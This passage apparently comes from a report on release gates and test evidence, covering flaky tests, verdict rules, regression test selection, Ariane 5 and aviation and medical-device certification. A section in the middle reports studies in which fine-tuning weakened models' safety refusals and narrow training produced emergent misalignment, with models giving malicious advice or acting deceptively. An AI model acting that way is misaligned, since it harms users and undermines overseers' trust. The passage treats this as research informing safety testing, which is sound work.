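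This is reasonable if the fault is in the test. If the fault is in the product, it's a generous rule. Suppose a defect makes the shop's agent reveal an address in 30% of conversations. The chance that the test fails three times in a row is 0.3^3 = 0.027, so under a rule of "pass on any of three attempts" the defect gets through 97.3% of the time. The table gives the chance of getting through for other defects and rules:

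| Defect shows up in | One attempt | Any of three attempts passes | Any of six attempts passes (Chromium's limit) | All three attempts must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 30% of runs | 70% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 34.3% |
| 50% of runs | 50% | 87.5% | 98.4% | 12.5% |
| 90% of runs | 10% | 27.1% | 46.9% | 0.1% |

Customers don't get the extra attempts, so each still has a 30% chance of meeting the defect, even though the gate almost always reports a pass. Running a test several times is a good way to measure reliability if the team counts every result, but keeping only the best one hides the failures.

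The table assumes that the attempts are independent, but reruns often fail together because whatever caused the first failure is still there. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a study in which the rerun feature of Maven, a common build tool, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky. Reruns therefore catch more defects than the table suggests, but many failed builds still pass when rerun. *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020) found that 4,586 of 8,384 builds (55%) that had failed their tests on Travis CI, a test service, passed after developers restarted them.

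Most of these discarded failures are false alarms, as *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) notes, though some come from sporadic bugs in the product. The best figures on causes come from Eck and colleagues' study of Mozilla, where developers found that about 24 of the 234 causes, or one in ten, were in the product's own code. These accounted for 34% of the flaky tests involving simultaneous operations, 15% of those caused by a failure to release memory or other resources, and 10% of those that depended on the type of machine. In every other category, the causes were in the tests. Another 24 of the 248 cases that the developers first looked at were permanent failures that somebody had mislabeled as flaky.

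Teams can also miss faults by distrusting tests that have been flaky in the past. Haben and colleagues studied 10,000 consecutive builds of Google's Chromium over about nine months. More than a third of the regression faults were revealed by tests that had been flaky at some other time. Software predicted which tests were flaky with 99.2% precision, but a team that followed its predictions would have dismissed 76.2% of the failures that revealed faults. The study understates the problem because it counted a failure as a fault only if it persisted through every rerun. A product defect that appears in 30% of runs would almost always have been classed as flaky.

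At Mozilla, when developers ignored failures from flaky tests, crash reports from Firefox users rose dramatically, according to a study cited in *230,439 Test Failures Later*. A team doesn't have to investigate every flaky failure in its test suite, which could take more time than it has. Even careful investigation often fails to find the cause. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) could identify the cause of only 36 of 86 flaky end-to-end tests from the test code and logs. But the list of critical tests is short, and a failure on it should count until someone has found a cause outside the product.

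### Verdicts that a later pass can't erase

Most of these problems come from reducing several different outcomes to two. ETSI's *The Testing and Test Control Notation version 3* (2021) defines TTCN-3, a language telecommunications engineers use to write tests for equipment and protocols, with five outcomes: none, pass, inconc (inconclusive), fail and error. A test starts with "none". The test program can set "pass", "inconc" or "fail", but only the test system can set "error", which it does when the test itself breaks down.

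The language also has overwriting rules, to which ITU (2006), the United Nations telecommunications agency's edition of the standard, gives a clause of their own. The verdicts have a fixed order:

none < pass < inconc < fail < error

During a test, a new verdict replaces the current one only if it is more severe. A refund test that records a fail and then two passes therefore ends as a fail.

This rule applies only within one run of a test, and each new run starts again from "none", so a release gate that borrows the scheme has to keep the worst verdict across all runs on the same build. Also, because "none" ranks below "pass", a test with two parts ends as a pass if one part passes and the other never reports anything. This order is right for stopping a pass from erasing a failure, but it doesn't reveal missing results, so the gate also needs a list of what should have run, as in Jeon's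 repair.

A recent gate for AI products deals with missing results directly. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a system that an Italian consulting firm uses to assess chatbots that answer questions from a company's documents. Each test case goes through several checks, some by simple rules and some by an AI judge. There are four possible decisions for each case and for the whole run. The software works down the list below and stops at the first line that applies:

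| Step | Decision on one case | Decision on the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not evaluable, if the case produced no results | Block, if any case is "block" |
| 2 | Block, if a critical or blocking check failed | Not evaluable, if every case is "not evaluable" |
| 3 | Manual review, if any other check that counts failed | Manual review, if any case is "manual review" or "not evaluable" |
| 4 | Promote | Promote |

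Suppose 199 of a run's 200 cases come out as "promote" and the last produces no results. An average over the available results would be perfect, but under this rule the one unevaluable case sends the whole run to manual review. Zeloni and colleagues call this property "no implicit pass", since missing evidence can never lead to promotion. The order of the steps also keeps an empty suite from being promoted. If a run has no cases, "every case is not evaluable" is vacuously true, so the run stops at step 2. The same logic led to the wrong result in Jeon's gate.

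The rule treats a case as not evaluable only if it has no results at all, so if four of a case's five checks pass and the fifth records no result, the formula still promotes it. The system avoids this in the situations its designers foresaw, by recording a malformed answer from the AI judge as a failed check and by making its safety rules report their own timeouts. A stricter version would compare each case's results with the checks it should have had. The published experiments tested the AI judge and a statistical comparison between versions, not this rule, so there is no evidence yet of how much it helps in practice.

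Manual review is also less strict than a pass-all gate, since a consultant may decide to promote the product anyway. If a critical test can't be evaluated, a pass-all gate blocks the release until the team runs the test or someone signs a waiver.

### When is it right to skip a test?

Some skips are harmless, and a gate that treats every skip as a failure would waste time and lead people to work around it. GitHub offers ways to skip checks partly because a check may not be relevant to a particular change. If the shop sells a second version of its agent that only answers questions about opening hours, that version doesn't need a refund test.

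Test results should separate "not applicable" from "not run". A test is not applicable if the situation it describes can't arise in that build. For example, the opening-hours agent has no refund tool, which a script can confirm by reading the tool definitions in the build's manifest. "The test server was down" and "we ran out of time" are reasons for "not run", because the situation can still arise and nobody knows what the agent would do. Jeon draws a similar distinction for counters that read zero. The shop's log might show no blocked refunds because the limit checked every request and no customer asked for more than $200, because no request could ever reach the limit, or because the limit was never switched on. One can establish the second explanation by inspecting the product without running it.

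Teams should set the conditions for "not applicable" when they write the test, and the gate should evaluate them from the contents of the build, before anyone sees a result. The record should then say "not applicable" and give the reason, so that a reviewer can check it. The consulting firm's gate does something like this when a conversation doesn't need documents. It leaves out the check for faithfulness to documents and omits the score.

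A very common reason for skipping a test is that the latest change seems unrelated to it. Suppose the shop's team changes only the wording of the agent's greeting and skips the refund test. The test still applies, because the agent can still pay refunds, and nobody has run it on this build. By skipping it, the team is claiming that last week's pass still holds, and it has to support that claim with an argument about what the change could have affected.

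## When can a result from an earlier build still count?

There is a good argument for letting the shop's team skip the refund test. Suppose the product were an ordinary program in which one function prints the greeting and another pays refunds. If the refund function never reads the greeting, then after the greeting is reworded, the refund test runs the same instructions on the same data as last week and must give the same result. The team would spend time rerunning it and learn nothing. Read literally, the rule still requires the rerun, because a new greeting makes a new build. That could even make the product less safe, if the team would otherwise have spent the time writing a new test.

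A result from an earlier build can still count if the change since then really can't affect the test. The fact that a change seems unrelated is poor evidence of this, as Firefox's developers found when restoring a scrollbar moved a search box. Better evidence is available for conventional software, but the methods that produce it don't extend to a model that has had further training.

### Choosing the tests that a change can reach

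Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, call a method of choosing tests "safe" if it picks every test in the existing suite that can expose a fault in the changed program. A year later Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, published an algorithm that does this under certain conditions:

1. Run every test on the old version and record its route through the code, meaning each move from one statement to the next.
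2. Lay out the old and new versions as flow charts and follow both from the beginning, in step.
3. Wherever the two charts first differ along a route, select every test that went that way on the old version.

Their example is a small program that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file with a negative number (which should produce an error message) and a file with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If a programmer rewords the error message, they only need to rerun the negative number test, because the other two tests never reached that line. If they change the line that checks for the next number, they need to rerun all three.

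The method is safe because a test it leaves out would execute the same statements in the same order as before. If each statement starts from the same data, the test will produce the same output, which was correct last time.

The savings depend heavily on the program. On seven small programs of 141 to 512 lines, the algorithm selected 55.6% of the tests on average, and 93.6% for one program. On a 49,316-line part of an internet game, it selected an average of 4.8% of 1,035 tests over five real updates. This saved roughly five hours of testing per update. A gate would probably save less, because an acceptance test exercises the whole product and most changes will touch something it uses.

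Running only one test for each piece of changed code reduces testing further, but it can miss a fault. In one faulty version of a text-replacement program, 4,658 of the 5,542 tests reached the changed code, but only three of them revealed the fault. A team that picked one of the 4,658 at random would have had a 0.064% chance of finding it.

### When "safe" selection isn't safe

Two of the guarantee's three assumptions are that every test passed on the old version and that the team can tell which tests still describe what the product should do. For example, if the shop lowers its refund limit to $100, an agent that refunds $200 still passes the old test but violates the new policy.

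The third assumption is hard to meet because everything else that could affect the output must stay the same when the code changes. Rothermel and Harrold call testing under this condition controlled regression testing, and they point out that the condition fails when a program moves to another machine. If the new machine has less memory, a test may fail without running any changed code. Timing, random choices, contact with outside systems and changes in data cause similar problems. When CrowdStrike's rule file crashed Windows in 2024, the program that read the file hadn't changed, so a method that compared only code would have selected no tests.

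NASA's *SWE-191*, a page of the agency's software handbook, allows less testing after very minor changes, but even then it requires teams to repeat the safety tests for safety-critical code and for any software that runs on the same platform. Including the other software makes sense because programs on the same platform compete for memory and processor time.

Rerunning every test doesn't fully solve the timing problem either. If two operations can finish in any order, a rerun tests only the order that occurs in that run. Rothermel and Harrold therefore suggest trying to control such effects instead of giving up on controlled testing.

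### Same inputs instead of same build

Build tools have a cruder method that covers more than code. Bazel, an open-source tool from Google, divides a build into small actions and computes a digest of each action's inputs, command and certain machine settings. If the digest matches one on record, Bazel fetches the stored output instead of repeating the action. *Test Caching*, a page in the software company VirtusLab's handbook, explains that Bazel similarly reuses a test's earlier result when its inputs haven't changed, and prints "(cached) PASSED".

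This method reruns some tests needlessly, because any change to an input file changes the digest, even if the test never reaches the changed line. But it detects changes to data and settings as well as code, as long as they are declared as inputs.

An earlier test result may no longer be valid if the test depends on something the build tool doesn't track. According to Bazel's *Test encyclopedia*, a test's outcome must depend only on declared files and on resources that stay constant, but Bazel doesn't yet enforce this. Bazel also doesn't track tools installed outside the project's workspace, so two programmers with different compilers can wrongly share a stored result.

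Builds commonly depend on inputs they don't declare. In *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems*, Zheng, Adams and Hassan (2024) recorded 150 million file operations while building 70 open-source projects with Bazel. Every project used software that Bazel didn't manage, which accounted for 2,439 of the 11,325 packages. For example, Bazel's standard Java rules compile code with a version of Java that Bazel controls, then test it with whichever version is installed on the machine. The study didn't count wrong test results, so it doesn't show how much harm these undeclared inputs cause.

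The date is another input that people forget. If a test checks that a customer can return a heater bought on March 1 under a 30-day limit, it will pass throughout March and fail in April, although no file has changed. VirtusLab advises labeling such tests so that Bazel always runs them.

When the recorded inputs are complete, though, the old result is as good as a new one, and the rule from the first section can be stated more precisely. Let *d*(*t*, *b*) be the digest of everything that can affect test *t* on build *b*, including the test itself and the machine's settings. The gate opens for *b* exactly when, for every critical test *t*, the records contain a pass under *d*(*t*, *b*) and no fail under it. The original rule is the special case in which every test depends on the whole build.

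The condition about failures matters because Bazel by default stores passes but not failures. If a flaky test fails, Bazel runs it again next time, and once it passes, Bazel reuses that pass until an input changes. This is convenient for a programmer, but in a release gate it amounts to rerunning a test until it passes.

### What the shop can carry over

The sharper rule saves little retesting for the shop's agent, because all four scenarios are conversations in which the model reads the whole system prompt, consults the tool definitions and sends its answer through the safety filter.

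| Change | Inputs that change | Old critical passes that still count |
|---|---|---|
| New background colour for the chat window | None | All four |
| New wording of the greeting | System prompt | None |
| Build B to build C | Safety filter, tool definitions | None |
| Further training of the model | Weights | None |

Applying the third row would have prevented the team's false pass. Data deletion had passed on build B, but two of its inputs, the filter and the tools, had changed, so the digests would not have matched. The second row covers the question about the greeting, which is part of the agent's system prompt and therefore an input to all four tests.

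The team can reuse more results by moving critical limits out of the prompt and into ordinary code. If the refund tool itself rejects any payment above $200, a test of that code doesn't depend on the prompt or the weights, so a pass still counts after either one changes. The team would still have to rerun the part of the scenario in which the agent refers the customer to a member of staff.

An AI agent's answers vary, so a rerun on the same inputs gives more evidence about how often it fails. That evidence may be worth having, but the earlier runs still count because they sampled the same system. A team that rents its model shouldn't carry over any results, because it can't compute the model's digest to check that the model is unchanged.

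### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 swerved, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One function aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff, so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but its designers kept it. The board presumed they didn't want to change software that worked.

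During those 40 seconds, the function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value never came near that limit. Ariane 5 flew a different path and built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so the value grew too large and the conversion failed. The unit then shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

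The engineers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4, but the board found no sign that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project's partners had jointly agreed to leave out of the system's requirements.

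Nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The board said engineers could have done this on the ground, by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation, and that the test would have exposed the fault. Engineers had a second opportunity to find it when they simulated complete flights, which they did many times, but they used a software model in place of the real unit. The original plan had included the real unit. The project dropped it from the simulations in 1992, partly because it had already passed its own tests. The board accepted the technical reasons for this decision but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that those tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit.

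After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure.

Rothermel and Harrold's method would have missed this too, since it compares code and the relevant code was practically the same. A digest of the software would also have matched. The flight path was an input, and the engineers knew that it had changed, so a complete list of inputs would have shown that the missing test was needed. The reasoning that replaced the test was also hard for outsiders to check. The source code didn't explain why the variables were unprotected, and the board found that the volume of documentation had in effect hidden the assumption from external reviewers. It recommended giving such justifications the same attention as the code. Engineers call a written argument of this kind a change impact analysis, and aviation has formal rules for it.

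### Does the argument work for neural networks?

Rothermel and Harrold's method works because different tests take different routes through a program. A neural network has hardly any separate routes, because its answers share the same weights. Some designs use only part of the network for each word, but training can alter any part. After further training, a safe method would therefore select every test, as would comparing digests.

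A developer might still hope that a little training on a narrow subject has little effect outside it, and OpenAI reasoned somewhat similarly about a near-final checkpoint of its model o1. Researchers can't prove this, but they have tested it with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialized set of examples.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They tested the models before and after on 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that the companies' own policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to nearly any harmful request. Ten examples with no harmful content, written to make the model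 put obedience first, had a similar effect on both models.

The third experiment is more relevant to a release team, since few developers set out to break their own product. It found that ordinary training sets meant to make a model more helpful also weakened its refusals, though less. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same pattern in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on school mathematics, sentiment classification or programming, the models complied with harmful requests more often. A team that saw only "improved arithmetic" in the change log would have had no reason to rerun the safety tests.

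These models are old and mostly small, and commercial developers normally mix safety examples into their later training, so the rates may be much lower for today's leading models. The experiments do show, however, that harmless training on one subject can change behaviour elsewhere.

### Emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals might be a kind of forgetting, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or acting deceptively. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code didn't do this, and neither did models trained on the same kind of insecure code when the data gave a harmless educational reason for it. The effect was strongest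 in GPT-4o and an open model with 32 billion parameters, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

The models answered normally most of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the original rates of the behaviour as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% rate is the fairer estimate of how widely the behaviour spread. At that rate, a critical test that runs only once would usually miss the fault.

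Later work reproduced the effect in other model families and with much smaller changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark from November 2026, cites studies that produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on a developer can train. Training leaves the original weights fixed and learns only one column and one row of numbers, whose product is added to one block of those weights. A developer who measured only the size of the change would have called it negligible.

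Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. The same benchmark cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially shifts the measured rate for identical answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow training, but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but the cure depended largely on the length of the training answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly.

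This is a fair criticism of sweeping claims about emergent misalignment, but it makes carrying over results from an earlier build harder to justify. If something as trivial as answer length affects whether a model's character changes, nobody can predict the likely effect from a description of the training data.

### Predicting or limiting the change

Several methods from 2026 try to predict or limit the damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations, the internal numbers a prompt produces, before any narrow training. They could use these to predict how well aligned the model's answers to the same prompts would be afterwards. This is more encouraging than Sheng and Lu's search, which found no signal that worked across tasks and updates, but it covers one kind of training and gives only a forecast. *From Parameter Dynamics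 to Risk Scoring* (2026) instead scores each training example by the risk it poses to safety, because harmless-looking examples get past filters that look for toxic text.

Other methods intervene during training. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, estimate the safety risk continuously and restrict the updates when it rises. They report that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters learned their task and stayed aligned under both ordinary and hostile training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a set of directions in one 14-billion-parameter model's activations that carried the broad misbehaviour. Blocking them throughout training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, but blocking the same directions in the weight updates instead only cut it to 26.6%.

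*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) explains why a model can meet a safety limit in training and still get worse on a particular test. A common approach caps the average damage over a set of safety prompts, where the damage to each prompt is the rise in its loss, −log *p*, and *p* is the probability that the model gives the safe reply. Suppose the cap is 0.1 and there are 1,000 prompts. Training could leave 950 of them unchanged and raise the loss on the other 50 by 2 each. The average would be exactly 0.1, so the model would meet the cap, but the safe reply on those 50 prompts would be only about 14% as likely as before (e^−2 ≈ 0.135). The paper proposes limiting the share of prompts that get unacceptably worse. This is closer to how a release gate works, but it still allows some prompts to get that much worse, and a critical test may be among them.

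These methods could help a release team spot a risky training set or identify scenarios that need extra attempts. None of them yet justifies skipping a critical test on a retrained model, because a forecast can be wrong about a critical case and a cap protects only the prompts that someone measured.

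## How do safety-critical industries tie test results to the certified version?

Makers of aircraft and medical devices have the shop's problem on a larger scale. Their tests can take years, the product changes throughout, and a team that restarted testing after every correction might never finish. Regulators have settled on a rule slightly looser than the pass-all gate. Makers must identify the version that produced each test result and account for every difference between that version and the one that goes into service.

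### No changes between inspection and test

Aircraft manufacturers run certification tests on a few aircraft and then sell many more, so the tests are useful only if the tested and sold aircraft share one design. US law calls this the type design, meaning the drawings, specifications and manufacturing processes that define the product.

Section 21.33 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Inspection and tests*) ties tests to the type design. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests an aircraft, engine, propeller or part, the applicant must show that the article's materials, parts and assembly conform to that design. Unless the FAA authorizes otherwise, nobody may then change the article before the applicant presents it for the test.

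This inspection compares the article with its drawings, so it can't show that the drawings are right. Technicians miswired the Mars Polar Lander's sensors because of a faulty drawing, and the sensors might still have passed this inspection.

Section 21.35, which the repair stations' trade association ARSA (2025) reprints in a training quiz, covers two kinds of flight test. Compliance tests determine whether the aircraft meets the regulations. Reliability tests give "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and work properly, and they take at least 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine. The applicant must fly the reliability tests on the same aircraft that showed compliance, "if practicable". That qualification makes the rule weaker than a release gate, but both are meant to produce a full set of results for one article.

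If the applicant finds a fault that could make further test data meaningless, it must also stop flying until it has corrected the fault. Passing tests on a version with a serious known fault is often wasted effort, because the team will have to repeat them on the corrected version.

### Conformity inspection, step by step

Software is easier to identify than an aircraft, because copies of a file can be exact. In *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to its own staff, the FAA lists what makes up a program's type design: at least its requirements, design description, source code, executable code, configuration index and accomplishment summary. (The last two are described below.) Every test that counts toward certification needs a conformity inspection, which goes roughly as follows:

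1. An FAA engineer confirms that the baseline, a fixed set of files and documents, complies with the type design and the approved plans. A private engineer whom the FAA has authorized can do this instead.
2. The engineer confirms that the software for the unit under test matches the baseline, and that every associated item is identified, under version control and up to date.
3. An inspector checks that the technicians took the right build and load files from the controlled library and followed the approved instructions for building and loading.
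4. The inspector checks the part number, the version number and the result of any integrity check in the unit itself.
5. The inspector compares the test set-up with the approved test plan.

Tests on a whole aircraft need a further inspection to show that the correct version is in the correct hardware and starts up properly. The inspector either watches the loading or obtains the manufacturer's loading records, which must identify the unit so that the inspector can trace it to the aircraft. The loading procedure should raise an error if the part or version numbers don't match.

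A typical integrity check is a cyclic redundancy check, which computes a short value from the file before and after loading. It works like the digest in a release gate and is good at catching accidental damage, but it offers little protection against sabotage because an attacker can easily construct a different file with the same value. A team worried about tampering should use a cryptographic digest.

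The inspection also covers the test equipment. If a manufacturer writes special software for a test, it must verify that software and control its version too. A stand-in can contain errors, as Boeing's thruster emulator did when it had the wrong map.

FAA staff mainly inspect samples rather than checking every result, and an example worksheet helps them decide how closely to look. It gives applicants points for factors such as experience, past problems and the novelty of the system. For the most critical software, a score below 80 suggests high FAA involvement, and a score above 130 still suggests medium involvement. Most of the evidence that a version passed its tests therefore comes from the company's own records, so those records have to be good.

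One reason the FAA gives for documenting the tested configuration is that the hardware or software may change after the tests, so the certified version may differ from the tested one.

### The records behind a certified program

Most companies show that their software is fit for certification by following DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in December 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts it as one way to do this, but not the only one. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect that a malfunction could have on the aircraft, and the amount of testing depends on the level:

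| Level | Worst effect of a malfunction | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition in every decision, showing that each can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount, but tests must cover the main requirements |
| E | None | The standard sets no objectives |

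DO-178C uses two documents, the configuration index and the accomplishment summary, to tie this testing to a version. The configuration index identifies the exact configuration of the software, much like the shop agent's manifest. A companion index lists the compilers and other tools, so that somebody can rebuild the same program years later. The accomplishment summary is the main document for showing that the team followed its plans. An unofficial template, StrictDoc's *Software Accomplishment Summary*, has headings for the software's identification, change history, status and a statement of compliance.

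DO-178C contains many objectives but seldom explains why meeting them makes software safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, tried to write out the missing argument as a chain of conclusions and premises. Their account of version control is the most useful part for a release gate:

- Without a clear label on each version of each item, nobody could be sure which item a piece of evidence was about.
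- Without control over loading, nobody would know which version was running in which system.
- Without a record of the tools, the team might not be able to recreate the program, since a different version of the compiler could produce slightly different code.
- Without change control and change review, the team would have to repeat each stage of development in full whenever a defect forced a change.

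Aviation avoids constant retesting by letting a company keep old test results if it controls and reviews its changes. A team with a loose change process can't justify keeping old results on the same grounds.

Holloway and Graydon often found no stated reason, in either DO-178C or its supporting documents, why a given set of objectives should be enough. The objectives may still be sound, and airliners have a very good safety record. But anyone who borrows a rule from DO-178C for a different kind of product has to work out whether the rule's unstated reasons still apply.

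### How change impact analysis carries results over

When a company modifies approved software, the FAA expects a change impact analysis. The company works out the extent of the change, what it could affect and which checks are needed to show that the software still does its job. It then runs those checks and summarizes the analysis in its certification plan or accomplishment summary. Unmodified software can usually keep its original approval on a new aircraft, provided that the aircraft doesn't need a more rigorous software level and the software has no unresolved safety problems from earlier use.

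In *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), the FAA suggests that the analysis of a software change should first identify the released baseline, then list the problems the change will fix and examine the processor, development tools, configuration data, interfaces and code. It should also cover parts that the change affects but doesn't alter.

An older and more detailed order, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), is no longer in force, but it shows what such an analysis involves. Suppose a programmer rewords a maintenance message in a flight computer. The engineers would ask questions like these:

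- Which requirements, code and tests refer to the message?
- Does the new wording use more memory, and how much is left? (Less than 5% remaining was an example of a worrying margin.)
- Does it take longer to process, and could that delay anything else? (Here the example was less than 10%.)
- Does any other part of the program read the message or depend on when it arrives?
- Did the team use the same compiler, with the same options?

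If the answers are reassuring, the company reruns the tests of the message and perhaps a few others, and the remaining results still count. The FAA told its staff not to judge a change by its number of lines. A one-line change to a timing limit could matter far more than 500 new lines of maintenance text.

This is the same reasoning as comparing digests of a test's inputs, except that engineers do it by judgment. That makes it more flexible, because they can conclude that a changed file doesn't matter to a given test, but also more prone to error.

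The 2011 order included a rule that might have prevented the Ariane 5 failure. Before reusing software and its results on another project, a company had to show that the range of inputs was equivalent to the original, that the software would do the same job on the same type of computer, and that equivalent system tests had been done. The order gives the example of an air data computer, which calculates speed and altitude from air pressure. The computer was approved for small piston-engined aircraft flying below 14,500 feet, and someone wants to install it unchanged in a business jet that flies at 50,000 feet. The original approval would not be enough, because the computer would be working in different conditions, as Ariane 4's software was on Ariane 5.

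The space and car industries have similar rules. NASA requires project managers to plan and run regression tests to show that a change has introduced no defects or security weaknesses into previously tested software. Assurance staff then confirm that the plan includes retesting all safety-critical code. Since even a minor change means repeating the safety tests, this is close to a pass-all gate for those tests. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, requires an impact analysis for each proposed change. It also requires the production release record to name the version, its configuration and the person responsible.

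### Which known faults may remain?

Certified aircraft fly with known software faults. The relevant FAA document, *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), covers systems that could contribute to a major failure or worse. An open problem report describes a problem that the company hasn't formally closed by the time of approval. The company puts each one into a class:

| Class | What the problem can do | What approval requires |
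|---|---|---|
| Significant | Lead to a catastrophic, hazardous or major failure, or affect compliance with operating rules | A fix, unless a mitigation or justification makes the effect on safety acceptable |
| Functional | Affect what the system does, with at most minor consequences for safety | A description of any limits on use and of whatever keeps the consequences minor |
| Process | Nothing in flight, but the team departed from its own procedures | A description of the lapse and a reason why it can't affect safety or function |
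| Life cycle data | Nothing in flight, but a document is deficient | A reason why the error can't affect safety or function |

In a release gate, a significant problem with no adequate mitigation counts as a failed critical test. The other classes cover failures that the company must disclose but may leave unfixed, such as the chatbot's wrong delivery dates.

A pass-all gate doesn't accept a mitigation in place of a passing test. In aviation, a company might keep the faulty software and tell pilots not to use the feature that triggers the fault. The shop could similarly have staff approve every refund by hand while the agent's $200 limit is unreliable. This can be safe, but it relies on people following the instruction, and the shop would be releasing a different product from the one it meant to sell.

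Several of the FAA's conditions make it harder to understate a problem. A report that fits more than one class goes into the most serious one. A supplier who can't tell whether a problem is functional or significant, because the answer depends on the aircraft, must classify it as significant. A mitigation under another company's control counts only if that company has confirmed it. A report stays open if engineers have verified the fix but not formally reviewed it. The company must also look for links between open reports, since faults that are harmless alone may be dangerous together.

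The company gives a summary of the open reports to the other companies they affect, and to the FAA on request. Each entry identifies the affected item, describes the problem in terms its readers can understand, and states the conditions under which it occurs. Applicants can propose another method because this one is guidance, not law.

### Which version's test reports must a device maker file?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, analyzed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the defect came from a software change made after the product first went on sale. These figures, published in the agency's 2002 guidance on software validation, are old, and they partly reflect that a product spends most of its life on the market. They still suggest that thorough testing of the first version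 does not protect patients from defects introduced by later updates.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires each test record to identify the version tested, along with the result, any anomalies, the hardware and software configuration, the tools, the date and the tester. If the maker changes the software during system testing, it must repeat tests as needed and check for unintended side effects. Before release, it must complete verification, evaluate known anomalies, and document which version it is releasing and how it produced that version.

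Under the FDA's 2023 guidance on device software submissions, a company should send the agency a report of system-level tests before selling any device, with the expected result, the observed result and a pass or fail for each test. For higher-risk devices, the agency also asks for reports of unit and integration tests.

The company also files a history of the versions it tested, with the changes in each. The last entry should be the version it will release. The FDA allows that version to differ from the tested one, but the company has to describe the difference and assess its effect on safety and effectiveness. The shop would have had to file a note saying "we tested data deletion on build B and are releasing build C, which has new tools and a new filter," and writing that would probably have led someone to run the test on build C.

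As in aviation, some faults may remain. The company lists the anomalies it hasn't fixed and explains how each could affect patients or users. Both regulators require a written assessment of each known failure, but neither runs a pure pass-all gate.

### Products with learned components

Under these rules, each time a maker retrains a model, it produces a new version that could require a new application to the regulator. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan submitted along with a device. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without applying again. The agency finalized its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

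The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and how the update will reach users.

A hypothetical company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and expects to retrain the model as hospitals buy new types of scanner. Its plan might require the retrained model to detect at least 90% of strokes on an independent set of scans from the new scanner, and to lose no more than one percentage point on scans from the older ones. If the retrained model reaches 93% on the new scanner but loses three points on an old one, the company keeps the existing version. If it later wants the software to detect tumours as well, it needs a new application, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

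This is the closest regulatory equivalent of the release gate in the first section. The FDA reviews the tests and thresholds before the model exists, so nobody can adjust them after seeing a disappointing result, and each new version has to meet them itself. The method works well for a device with one narrow task, because the company can collect cases with known answers and describe the likely changes in advance. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything its users might ask.

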